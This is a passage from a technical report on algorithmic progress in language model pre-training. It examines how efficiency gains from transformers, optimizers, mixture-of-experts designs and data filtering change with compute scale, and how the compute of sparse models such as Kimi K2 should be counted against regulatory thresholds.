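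The largest transformer in these experiments used roughly 2 × 10^17 operations, judging by its size and its 40 training tokens per parameter. The estimate for 2023 extends the curves across almost five more orders of magnitude, so small errors in the exponents change it greatly. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by raising and lowering the 0.026 difference between the transformer and LSTM exponents by a quarter. When they kept the curves tied to the measured loss at 10^16 operations, they got totals from 485 to 35,860. Changing the exponent and leaving the rest of the formula alone gave totals from 17 to 2.16 million, but this second test overstates the uncertainty because it also changes the losses inside the range they measured.

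Random error in the fit is at most 0.001 on each exponent. Tuning is a bigger concern, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have published little on scaling LSTMs. Better settings for large LSTMs might make their curve steeper. Gundlach and colleagues did check a two-layer LSTM, but it did worse than the one-layer version at every size. Their results could also understate the transformer's advantage, because they trained on passages of only 128 tokens and the advantage may be larger on long passages.

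They ran no experiments on training data, which some researchers now consider the main source of recent progress. Their total of 3,360 also leaves out data and tokenizers. Adding their own rough estimates for both, counted as level gains, would lower the scale-dependent share from 88% to about 74%.

The trend-fitting approach attributes a much smaller gain to the transformer. Ho and colleagues estimated that it improved efficiency by a factor of 6.6 for a run of 10^22 operations, with a confidence interval of 3.2 to 28, compared with 352 in the reconstruction. Their formula also includes a yearly rate of progress, which may have absorbed some of the transformer's growing advantage as runs got larger.

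Sanderson and colleagues reached a similar view of the transformer using a different method. They reviewed the original papers on seven advances and estimated the gain from each, putting the transformer's at a factor of 20 to 50. They classed the transformer as compute-dependent, meaning that it helps mainly at large scale. They then tested five of the other advances by training models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

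| Change | Their label | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention, which compares each token with only some earlier ones | Compute-dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention, which shares part of the comparison to save memory | Compute-dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalisation | Compute-independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Compute-independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
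| Both of these plus FlashAttention | Compute-independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The "compute-independent" gains all shrank when the model roughly doubled in size, which would make them transient. But every run stopped after 50,000 steps, while the full-size model needs about 600,000 to converge, so the larger model may have been further from convergence. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gain from a set of changes including rotary encoding and better normalisation barely changed with scale.

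These experiments are weak evidence for either label, partly because the results for the larger model are inconsistent. Sparse attention finished with a loss of 3.42, compared with 3.54 for the baseline. By the paper's own definition that is a gain above 1, but the paper lists 0.96.

### Why yearly estimates run from 3 to 60

Estimates of the current yearly rate differ even more than the historical totals. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The compute needed for a given capability falls a hundredfold in about four years at the low end of that range and in about 14 months at the high end.

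Several estimates are near the low end. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 blog post, lists the eight-month halving time alongside a guess of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a figure of about 3 from *The Price of Progress* (2025). The last figure concerns the cost of running models, not training them. *The Price of Progress* tracked how fast the price of a given benchmark score fell, used only open models to reduce the effect of changing profit margins, and divided out the falling price of hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, also estimates progress from benchmark scores and finds a rate somewhat higher than earlier work but broadly consistent with it.

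The figure of 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. The analysis combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmarks run by the company Artificial Analysis. For each score, it fits a line through the models that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model. Based on a weighted average of the slopes, with weights chosen by judgement, the training compute needed to reach a given score falls by 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 60.

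| Estimate | Gain per year | What it tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | Rebuilt pre-training methods as compute grows, 2012 to 2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7 | Loss after pre-training, 2012 to 2023 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 | Price of running open models, adjusted for hardware |
| MIRI | 60 | Lowest training compute to reach a given benchmark score |

Much of the spread comes from what each estimate includes. Estimates based on loss after pre-training leave out the effects of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which can raise benchmark scores a lot for little extra compute. A developer that is catching up may also train on the outputs of stronger models, and the compute used to train those models doesn't appear in the developer's total.

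The estimate also depends on which models are included. Following the record-holders at each score gives a few unusual models a large influence, so *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a discussion of the estimate, prefers the median slope. Three of the middle score levels give rates of 17 to 26 times a year. The data also lack proprietary models whose compute outsiders can't estimate well. According to the same discussion, this probably makes the measured rate too low.

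A catch-up rate tracks ever smaller runs reaching a fixed capability, so a transient gain can count in full. This makes it a reasonable guide to how quickly a once-advanced capability becomes available below a threshold of 10^25 operations. It can't be used as a frontier rate to conclude that a run of 10^26 operations becomes 60 times more effective each year, because gains that work in small runs may fade before that scale.

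### Do better optimizers stop helping at scale?

Better optimizers are the clearest candidate for a transient gain. Wen and colleagues found that Muon's gain over AdamW shrank as models grew, whereas Qiu and colleagues kept it near a factor of 1.4 by rescaling the optimizer settings.

Even in the first of these studies, the decline depends on whether a developer spends extra compute on a larger model or on more data. For a model of fixed size, the gain from matrix-based optimizers rose with the amount of training data. With 16 times the usual amount of data, an optimizer called Soap overtook Muon as the best one for models of 300 million parameters. The forecast that Muon would fall behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters assumed the usual amount of data, and Wen and colleagues did not train a model of that size to check it.

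Qiu and colleagues showed that poor settings could easily produce such a decline. Their rule adjusts the learning rate to suit each layer's shape and reduces weight decay in proportion to the model's width. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every step. When they used Muon with a different rule that works well for AdamW, its gain in the 1.4-billion-parameter model dropped below 1.1. They also tried halving and doubling the settings from their own rule for the larger models, and neither change improved the results.

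Some of the researchers behind the original finding have since proposed a remedy in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026). It builds on the fact that many layers in a modern transformer are followed or preceded by normalisation. Doubling all the weights in such a layer barely changes the model's output, which depends mainly on the direction of the weights, treated as one long vector. How fast that direction changes depends on the size of each update relative to the size of the weights. Weight decay controls this speed only indirectly, by keeping the weights from growing.

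The Hyperball method rescales the weights to their original overall size after each step and fixes the size of the update, so the learning rate alone sets how far the weights' direction turns. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball had a gain of 1.2 to 1.3 over AdamW, compared with about 1.1 for ordinary Muon, and the gain grew with longer training. The best learning rate also shifted less as models became wider or deeper, by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 2 to 4.

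The largest test compared Muon with Hyperball against AdamW on models of 8 billion parameters, each trained on 159 billion tokens, or about 8 × 10^21 operations. Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower. Wen, Dang and colleagues don't convert this into compute, but both DeepMind's loss formula and the transformer curve fitted by Gundlach and colleagues suggest a compute gain of roughly 1.7 to 1.8 times. That is surprisingly large compared with the gain of 1.2 to 1.3 times in the smaller models. The researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand, so poor settings for AdamW could explain some of the gain.

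It is also unclear why Hyperball works. *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026) traces its behaviour to a larger effective learning rate early in training. If that is the main cause, a better learning-rate schedule might give ordinary optimizers some of the same benefit, and Hyperball's gain over a well-tuned baseline would shrink.

Current evidence suggests that the gain from Muon shrinks as models grow if developers reuse settings suited to small models or AdamW, but stays fairly level if they scale the settings properly. The gain from the older switch from SGD to AdamW also seems fairly level, since Gundlach and colleagues found little difference in how the two scale, although SGD was much less stable. Developers have used Muon to train models with a trillion parameters, which shows that it works at that size, but measuring its gain there would require a second, equally expensive run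 with a well-tuned AdamW.

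## Mixture-of-experts models

Gundlach and colleagues assumed that mixture-of-experts models have a twofold efficiency gain over dense transformers that is the same at every scale. Researchers who measured the gain at several scales concluded in 2022 that it shrinks as models grow, but since 2024 most have concluded that it increases.

### How a router chooses experts

Each layer of a standard transformer has two main parts. Attention lets a token draw on the tokens before it, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. The feed-forward networks hold most of the parameters. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces its single feed-forward network with many of them, called experts, and adds a small router that works as follows:

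1. The router takes the list of numbers that represents the token at that point in the model and multiplies it by a small learned matrix, which gives one score per expert.
2. It selects the few experts with the highest scores.
3. Those experts process the token, and the others do nothing.
4. The layer adds up the chosen experts' outputs, giving more weight to experts with higher scores.

Each layer usually has its own router, so a token can go to different experts at every layer.

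Selecting the top experts is an all-or-nothing step, so the training program can't calculate how a small change to the router would affect the selection. As Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022) explain in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, the usual solution is to train the router through the weights in the last step, which do change smoothly. Routers also tend to send most tokens to a few experts, so the rest learn very little. To counter this, developers commonly add a penalty for uneven use of experts to the training loss, according to Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) in *Slicing and Dicing*.

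### Total and active parameters

A model's total parameters include every expert. Its active parameters for a given token are those in the experts chosen to process it and in the parts that always run, such as attention.

Ling-mini-beta, a test model that Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Towards Greater Leverage*, has 17.5 billion total parameters, but only 0.85 billion are active for each token. Each of its mixture-of-experts layers has 384 experts for the router to choose from and one shared expert that processes every token. The router picks 12 for each token, so 13 of the 385 experts (3.4%) run. Each expert has about 2.4 million parameters, so a layer's experts hold about 910 million parameters, of which a token uses about 31 million.

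Training compute follows the active parameters. An expert that did not process a token performed no operations on it in the forward pass. It also had no effect on the prediction, so the backward pass has nothing to calculate for it. The rule for dense models therefore becomes

C ≈ 6 × N_active × D

In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) compared this rule with a detailed count of the operations in each part of the model. The two estimates were close at every level of sparsity, and the gap narrowed as models grew. The rule omits part of the router's work, which increases with the total number of experts. By their formula, routing adds about 4% to the compute for Ling-mini-beta.

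Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about 1 trillion total parameters and 32 billion active ones, and its training used 15.5 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

Using the total parameters by mistake would give 9.3 × 10^25, about 31 times too much. That would put the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and nearly at the American threshold of 10^26, when the correct figure is below both.

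Newer models have similar proportions. The Korean model A.X K2 has 688 billion total parameters and 33 billion active ones, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). The model was pre-trained on 8.2 trillion tokens, which implies about 1.6 × 10^24 operations. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones, according to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026). A model with 104 billion active parameters reaches 10^25 operations after about 16 trillion tokens.

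### The 2022 result: a gain that fades

Clark and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, trained 168 models, including dense ones for comparison. They used six base sizes, from 15 million to 1.3 billion parameters, three routing methods and between 2 and 512 experts. The router chose one expert per token, so the base size N was also roughly the number of active parameters. They fitted the loss with

log L = a log N + b log n + c log N log n + d

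where n is the number of experts. (The full version replaces n with a quantity that levels off when there are very few or very many experts.) For the best routing method, a was −0.082, b was −0.108 and c was 0.009.

The third term makes the gain depend on scale. The effect of adding experts is b + c log N, which moves towards zero as N grows because b is negative and c is positive. Ten times as many experts lower the loss by about 9.5% with a base model of 15 million parameters, and by about 6% with one of 1.3 billion. When the fit is extrapolated, experts stop helping at 937 billion parameters for the best method and at about 85 billion for the other two.

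The predicted cutoff for the best method was more than 700 times the size of the largest base model in the sweep, so small errors in b change it greatly. If b were −0.098 instead of −0.108, the cutoff would fall from about a trillion parameters to about 80 billion. Clark and colleagues warned about this sensitivity. They also trained one larger model, with a base of about 7 billion parameters, and it still clearly beat its dense equivalent.

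A bigger problem was that every model in the main experiment was trained on the same 130 billion tokens. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that amount suits a model of 6.5 billion parameters. A model at the 937-billion-parameter cutoff would get 0.14 tokens per parameter, and no developer would train one that way. Clark and colleagues said their numbers held only for 130 billion tokens and expected the cutoff to rise with more data.

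### Longer training and smaller experts

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, varied both the amount of training data, from 16 to 130 billion tokens, and the size of the experts. Earlier designs usually made each expert as large as the feed-forward network it replaced. If a developer splits each expert into 16 smaller ones and has the router choose 16 times as many, the compute in the experts stays the same, but the router can combine them in many more ways. The number of pieces each expert is split into is called the granularity, G.

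They ran more than 100 experiments on models with 129 million to 3.7 billion total parameters and granularities from 1 to 16. Each mixture-of-experts layer held 64 times as many parameters as one token used. They then added granularity to DeepMind's loss formula:

L = E + (A + g/G^δ)/N^α + B/D^β

N is the total number of parameters here, and g and δ determine how much using smaller experts helps. The dense models follow the same formula without the granularity term.

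| | E | A | α | B | β | g | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts | 0.47 | 18.1 | 0.115 | 30.8 | 0.147 | 2.1 | 0.58 |
| Dense | 0.47 | 16.3 | 0.126 | 26.7 | 0.127 | – | – |

The larger β means mixture-of-experts models benefit more from extra data. When Krajewski and colleagues chose the best model size, amount of data and granularity for each budget, a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10^20 operations matched a dense model trained with 20 times as many. They predicted that the gain would exceed 40 times at 10^25 operations.

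They explain the earlier result by saying that mixture-of-experts models need longer training to outperform dense ones, so a fixed number of tokens puts larger ones at a greater disadvantage. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow from their formula. With the coefficients above and 130 billion tokens, the formula predicts that a mixture-of-experts model outperforms a dense model with the same number of active parameters at every size, even with large experts.

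The figure of 40 is also uncertain. The largest mixture-of-experts runs appear, from their size and data, to have used less than 10^20 operations, so the prediction for 10^25 extends the curves by more than five orders of magnitude. The rounded coefficients in the table give a gain closer to 30 at that scale.

Later experiments support the idea that data matters. Li, Rothermel and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models with up to 6.6 billion total parameters. Mixture-of-experts models with 50 million or more active parameters often beat dense ones, even when badly configured, but those with 10 or 20 million consistently failed to. When the researchers trained the 10-million-parameter models on 20 times as much data and the 20-million-parameter models on 5 times as much, the results came close to those at 50 million. A developer who tested the design only on the smallest models, with the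 usual amount of text, would have concluded that it gives no gain.

### Measuring the gain at several budgets

The most direct measurement of f(C) comes from Tian and colleagues, who work on the Ling models at Ant Group. They call the compute-equivalent gain over a dense model "efficiency leverage". They trained more than 300 models, with budgets from about 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 operations.

They first worked out how the best learning rate, batch size and split between model size and data change with compute, separately for dense and mixture-of-experts models. At 10^22 operations, their formulas put the optimal amount of training data at about 320 billion tokens for the mixture-of-experts model and about 180 billion for the dense model. In the main experiments, they trained every model on more than three times its optimal amount of data, to imitate what developers do.

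The gain rose with compute in every design they tested and was larger when a smaller share of the experts ran. Their fitted formula combines compute, this share and granularity. The table gives its values for a granularity of 12, close to the best they found. (They define granularity differently from Krajewski, so the same value means experts half as large.) The paper doesn't state the bases of its logarithms, so these figures use base 10 for compute and base 2 for granularity, which reproduce its published prediction of just over 7 at 10^22.

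| Share of experts that run | 10^18 | 10^20 | 10^22 | 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| 3.1% | 2.9 | 4.5 | 7.2 | 15 |

In the bottom row, the gain grows by about 26% with each tenfold increase in compute, which corresponds to a loss curve about 10% steeper than the dense one. The last column is uncertain because it is a long extrapolation, and more so because the curves behind it have no floor E. Adding experts has diminishing returns. At 10^22 operations, the formula never gives a gain above about 14, however many experts the model has.

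Tian and colleagues tested the prediction for 10^22 operations by training Ling-mini-beta and a dense model of 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. Ling-mini-beta used about 5 × 10^21 operations and the dense model about 3.7 × 10^22. Their final losses differed by about 0.01, and the average benchmark scores were 45.5 for Ling-mini-beta and 44.0 for the dense model, which puts the gain at about 7. The gain would have been about 5 if it had stopped growing at 3 × 10^20 operations, the largest budget in the fit. This is only one pair of runs, but it tests the forecast at more than ten times that budget.

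These gains are much smaller than the 20-fold gain Krajewski and colleagues found at 10^20. Tian and colleagues point out that the earlier models ran a smaller share of their experts and used the same training settings at every budget, whereas Tian and colleagues adjusted theirs to the budget. A poorly tuned dense baseline would inflate the gain, though neither paper shows how much of the difference comes from this.

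Abnar and colleagues at Apple tested directly whether the gain from sparsity fades as compute increases. They trained models with up to 98% of their experts inactive, at budgets from 3 × 10^19 to 10^21 operations. Sparser models had a lower loss at every budget, and the slope of loss against sparsity did not change noticeably across budgets. Because the loss curve flattens as compute increases, the same reduction in loss takes more compute to achieve at a larger budget. Their result therefore fits a growing gain better than a constant one, although a factor of 33 in compute is a narrow range for telling the two apart.

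### Comparison at equal size

All these gains depend on the developer being able to use a model with far more total parameters than the dense alternative. In *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025) removed that advantage by comparing mixture-of-experts and dense models with the same total parameters and training compute and, in some runs, the same text. They trained nearly 200 models of about 2 billion parameters and more than 50 of about 7 billion.

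The best mixture-of-experts models used about 20% of their parameters per token at both 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. At 2 billion, such a model beat a dense model with equal compute and came close to one with 1.8 times as much. Interpolating between the two dense runs gives a compute-efficiency gain of about 1.4 times. At 7 billion, the best mixture-of-experts model had a higher average score in every benchmark category than a dense model with 1.9 times its compute. The first comparison uses prediction error and the second uses task scores, so the two figures don't establish a trend with size.

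Abnar and colleagues also studied models of fixed total size, but found that the best share of inactive experts rises as models get larger. Li, Xuyang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to undertraining, since Abnar's group trained models of up to 30 billion total parameters with only 10^20 operations. Li's group tested models only up to 7 billion parameters, so the 20% figure may not hold for much larger models.

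A model that uses fewer parameters per token can train on more tokens with the same compute, and the best 2-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model needed 4.6 times as much text as its dense counterpart. Repeating text can partly replace new text. At 7 billion parameters, the mixture-of-experts model still had a lower prediction error than the dense one when both trained on the same limited text, but more than two passes over the data always gave worse results than training on fresh text. Repetition hurt knowledge most. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the best model's score fell from 32.9 to 24.6 with repeated text, below the 25 expected from random guessing.

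### Memory, communication and reasoning

Every expert has to be in memory even though few run at once. At 16 bits per parameter, Kimi K2 takes about 2 terabytes, while a dense model with the same compute per token would need 64 gigabytes. When memory is the main constraint, a developer can choose fewer experts and train for longer. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) fitted a joint formula to more than 280 runs with up to 5 billion total parameters and found that mixture-of-experts models can make better use of a given amount of memory than dense ones.

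Large models spread their experts over many chips, so the chips must constantly exchange tokens, and some sit idle if the router sends more tokens to certain experts. Li, Xuyang and colleagues included dense models with nearly twice the compute partly to allow for this lower chip utilisation. Very small experts also add routing work. In one of the small models that Krajewski and colleagues timed, a granularity of 8 gave better results than a finer granularity of 16 for the same training time. These overheads don't change a FLOP count much, but they limit how much of the gain developers can use in practice.

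The gain also varies by task. Clark and colleagues found that a model with a 110-million-parameter base and 32 experts matched a dense model of 370 million parameters on their own validation text. It matched a dense model of 284 million on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and one of 535 million on The Pile, a varied collection of text.

Extra experts seem to help more with recalling facts than with reasoning. Abnar and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Jelassi and colleagues, in which memorisation kept improving as the number of experts rose, while reasoning levelled off and fell behind that of dense models with the same total parameters. Abnar and colleagues found that models with equal loss usually did equally well on tasks whatever their sparsity, but that sparser models did worse at reading comprehension. They suggest that such tasks depend more on compute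 per token. Letting the models write out intermediate steps, which adds compute, helped mixture-of-experts models more than dense ones.

Ling-mini-beta's results are more mixed. It scored lower than the dense model on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks (35.7 against 48.0), but higher on a test of multi-step logic (61.3 against 55.6) and on competition mathematics (29.8 against 23.7). A sevenfold efficiency gain measured by loss can therefore be much larger or smaller for a particular skill.

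### The shape of f(C)

For models trained on enough data, the evidence suggests that the efficiency gain from mixture-of-experts grows with compute between about 10^18 and 5 × 10^21 operations. The evidence is strongest up to 3 × 10^20, where Tian and colleagues measured the gain at several budgets and tuned both the mixture-of-experts and dense models. Above that, it comes mainly from Ling-mini-beta. The fading gain reported in 2022 applies when models grow but their training data doesn't.

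The gain from adding experts may not keep growing with scale. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions in which adding experts mainly lowers the loss curve without making it steeper, so the gain would stay level. The same paper cites a study of models above 50 billion parameters with fine-grained experts, which found that they match or exceed dense models at similar or lower active compute. This is evidence against the gain fading at larger sizes, but it doesn't show whether the gain is still growing.

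Kimi K2 used about 600 times as much compute as Ling-mini-beta, and measuring the gain at that scale would require training a dense model to the same loss with several times Kimi K2's compute. If the gain stayed at a factor of 7 above Ling-mini-beta's scale, a mixture-of-experts run of 10^25 operations would match a dense run of 7 × 10^25. If the gain kept growing as the Ling formula predicts, the same run would match a dense run of about 1.5 × 10^26.

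## Filtering the training data

Filtering improves a model by removing low-quality text from the training data. Good text is limited, and larger runs need more of it, so the gain from filtering may well fade with scale. Some researchers nevertheless credit better data with most of the recent progress in pre-training.

### How developers filter web text

Much training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, extracted 240 trillion tokens from it and built a standard test for filters. Researchers choose a subset of the text, train a model on it with fixed settings, and score the model on 53 tasks. The team's own dataset, DCLM-Baseline, takes four steps to build:

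1. A program extracts the readable text from each page's code.
2. Simple rules remove pages that don't look like useful English prose. One rule requires at least two common words such as "the" or "of", and another removes pages that repeat themselves too much.
3. Deduplication removes copies and near-copies of the same text.
4. A small classifier scores each remaining page, and the researchers keep the top 10%.

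The classifier was trained on about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text and half random web pages. The good examples that worked best were instructions with answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the pages selected using these examples scored 41.0 on a set of 22 tasks, compared with 35.7 when the good examples came from Wikipedia. Keeping the top 20% of pages instead of the top 10% lowered the score to 38.7. The full filtering process leaves 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the original pool.

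### How much compute a filter saves

Li, Fang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from DCLM-Baseline. It scored 64% on the academic test MMLU, close to the 66% of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which took 6.6 times as much compute. But Meta trained its model on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, far beyond the compute-optimal amount, where extra compute adds little. Some of the 6.6-fold difference is due to this long training rather than to data quality.

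The differences are smaller when the model and training budget stay the same. Four well-known web datasets scored between 34.2 and 36.9 on the 22 tasks, compared with 41.0 for text chosen by the classifier. According to Gundlach and colleagues, most of the older web datasets in this test differ in compute efficiency by no more than a factor of 3, for training runs of 10^20 to 10^22 operations.

The ranking of filters also changed little with scale. Scores for ten filtering methods on models of 2.8 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.98 with scores at 6.9 billion. This is limited evidence of a durable gain, because the test gives larger models larger pools of data. At every scale, the pool holds about 57 times as many tokens as the model trains on, so even a filter that keeps 1.6% leaves nearly enough to train without repeating data. Developers can't enlarge the web to match their compute.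 *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that web data grows roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially.

### What repetition costs

A developer who runs out of filtered text can train on it again, but each pass teaches the model less. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured this with more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters. They replaced the number of training tokens in DeepMind's loss formula with an effective number:

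D' = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. By this formula, four passes over the same text are worth one pass over 3.7 times as much distinct text, and 16 passes are worth one pass over about 10.5 times as much. No amount of repetition is worth more than one pass over 16 times as much. In one test, a model trained on four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on a single pass over 178 billion.

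Suppose a developer has a fixed pool of 10 trillion distinct tokens and a filter that keeps the best 10%, or 1 trillion. Suppose also that a filtered token is worth three unfiltered ones the first time a model sees it. The table compares how much useful data the filtered text and the whole pool provide, using the rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

| Training compute | Tokens needed | Passes over filtered text | Passes over whole pool | Advantage of filtered text |
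|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 0.58 trillion | Under 1 | Under 1 | 3.0 |
| 10^24 | 1.8 trillion | 1.8 | Under 1 | 3.0 |
| 10^25 | 5.8 trillion | 5.8 | Under 1 | 2.6 |
| 10^26 | 18 trillion | 18 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 10^27 | 58 trillion | 58 | 5.8 | 0.9 |

At 10^27 operations, the filtered text has nearly reached its ceiling of 16 trillion effective tokens, and the developer would do better without the filter. The formula probably overstates the benefit of heavy repetition, because it leaves out any harm from extra passes. In one of the experiments, a model that made 44 passes began to get worse partway through training.

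### When less filtering works better

In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) found such a reversal in practice, although their models match images with captions and don't generate text. They started with 128 million image-caption pairs and tested a popular filter that keeps the 10% whose captions fit best. After training on 128 million pairs, counting repeats, the model trained on filtered data had an average accuracy on 18 tasks 7.5 percentage points higher than the model trained on unfiltered data. Beyond about 450 million pairs, the model trained on unfiltered data did better. By then, the other model had seen each of its pairs more than 30 times.

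The best cut-off also loosened as compute increased. Using another way of scoring the pairs, Goyal, Maini and colleagues estimated that developers should keep the top 10% for runs of up to 100 million pairs, the top 20% for up to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that. The exact crossing points may not carry over to language models, because image-caption models learn by comparing each pair with many others, so doubling the pool quadruples the number of possible comparisons. The researchers warn that a pool ten times larger might delay the reversal considerably.

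For language models, the most direct evidence comes from *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* by Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026). They trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on random samples of the DataComp-LM pool, from 670 million to 10 billion tokens, for as many passes as helped. On the smallest sample, they compared five filters with no filtering. For models of 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text eventually gave a lower loss than all five, even though only 28% of it passed the filter for English. The smallest model showed no sign of ever doing better on unfiltered text than on most of the filtered sets.

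Repetition therefore explains only part of this, because model size also matters. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model has enough capacity to learn from bad text without disturbing what it learns from good text. They tested this by adding web pages with shuffled words to the training data. The 15-million-parameter model got worse, but the 330-million-parameter model improved after enough training in all but the most extreme case.

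They then estimated that the full 240-trillion-token pool would start to outperform RefinedWeb, a moderately strict filter that kept 13% of their sample, at around 10^30 operations, or 100,000 times the EU's threshold. If that is right, a filter of this kind will still be better than none in any run planned today. The estimate extends a trend from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to a pool 24,000 times larger, so it could be off by a lot. It is also an estimate of when the gain disappears, not of when it begins to shrink. DCLM-Baseline's filters kept only 2.1% of the same sample, so that text would run short much sooner.

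Better training settings can slow the decline. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compared ten passes over DCLM-Baseline text with one pass over a RefinedWeb set ten times larger. The repeated text gave better benchmark scores at several compute budgets, the largest about 2 × 10^22 operations, but only with stronger weight decay. In the largest runs, doubling the weight decay raised the score for ten passes from 0.489 to 0.523, but a single pass over fresh text of the same quality still scored higher, at 0.550.

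This result doesn't contradict the one from Mohri and colleagues, who also repeated the unfiltered text and kept training until it stopped helping. Fang and colleagues expect the looser filter to work better if data becomes much scarcer than compute and developers repeat both sets.

A developer can also repeat only the best material and fill the rest of the run with fresh web text. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) tested this approach and found that the best number of repeats for mathematical text rose with model size.

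### Keeping more text and rewriting it

*Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) argues that strict filters suit long training runs poorly. About 80% of DCLM-Baseline consists of near-duplicates that its deduplication missed, which leaves roughly 1 trillion distinct tokens. A run of 15 trillion tokens would go through them about 15 times.

Researchers at the chip company NVIDIA built a dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. They scored each page with three classifiers and used the highest score, because each classifier alone missed many good pages. They also stopped applying the simple rules to high-scoring pages after finding that they removed 18% of the best text.

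The strict filter was still better for a short run. In a test of 8-billion-parameter models trained on 1 trillion tokens, 73% of them from the dataset under test, the model trained on the full dataset scored 53.0 on MMLU and the one trained on a strict 1.1-trillion-token subset scored 59.0. For a long run, a similar model trained on 15 trillion tokens scored 70.3, compared with 65.3 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. No model was trained on the strict subset for 15 trillion tokens, so the experiment doesn't show that keeping more text helped. The argument for keeping more text rests on the earlier findings about repetition.

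Synthetic text makes up 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens. A 12-billion-parameter model rewrote poor pages in the style of Wikipedia to remove errors and clutter. It also turned about 450 billion tokens of good pages into 1.5 trillion tokens of summaries, lists of facts, and questions with answers. By the rule of two operations per parameter per token, the rewriting took around 10^23 operations, about a seventh of the compute for the 15-trillion-token run. NVIDIA could leave this compute out of the total under the EU's rules because it published the rewritten text.

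Rewriting adds variety but few new facts, so a rewritten page is probably worth more than a repeated page and less than a new one. Mohri and colleagues describe two possibilities. If poor text contains useful information, synthetic text only delays the point at which unfiltered data gives better results. If poor text mainly keeps a model from memorising its training data, synthetic text might always be better. Developers can also have a stronger model write new material, which passes on some of what that model has learned.

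Computer code is another source of training data. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of the training text with code without lowering average scores on language tasks. They estimate that doubling the data by adding code, then making four passes over it all, is about as good as having eight times as much text.

### The case for a durable gain

In theory, selecting data can make the loss curve steeper. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) studied a simple classifier that learns from examples labelled by another classifier. With random examples, error falls as a power law in the number of examples, because new ones are increasingly likely to repeat what the model has already learned. If the developer keeps only the hardest examples, error can fall exponentially with the number kept. Image classifiers trained on selected examples from three standard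 datasets also improved faster than a power law.

This works only if the developer keeps a smaller share of the examples as the pool grows. If the share stays the same, the theory predicts that error soon returns to the ordinary power law, with no lasting advantage. To train on ten times as many selected examples, the developer therefore needs a pool more than ten times as large. When examples are scarce, Sorscher and colleagues recommend keeping easy examples instead of hard ones. A later paper, *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023), argues that methods that score individual examples generally fail when they discard 70% or more of the data, so they can't beat the power law in that range.

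Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a technology podcast, and Han (2026) offer more recent evidence in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years, trained the resulting models with up to 10^19 operations, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, the newer data gave a compute gain of 12.0 and the newer designs gave a gain of 3.7.

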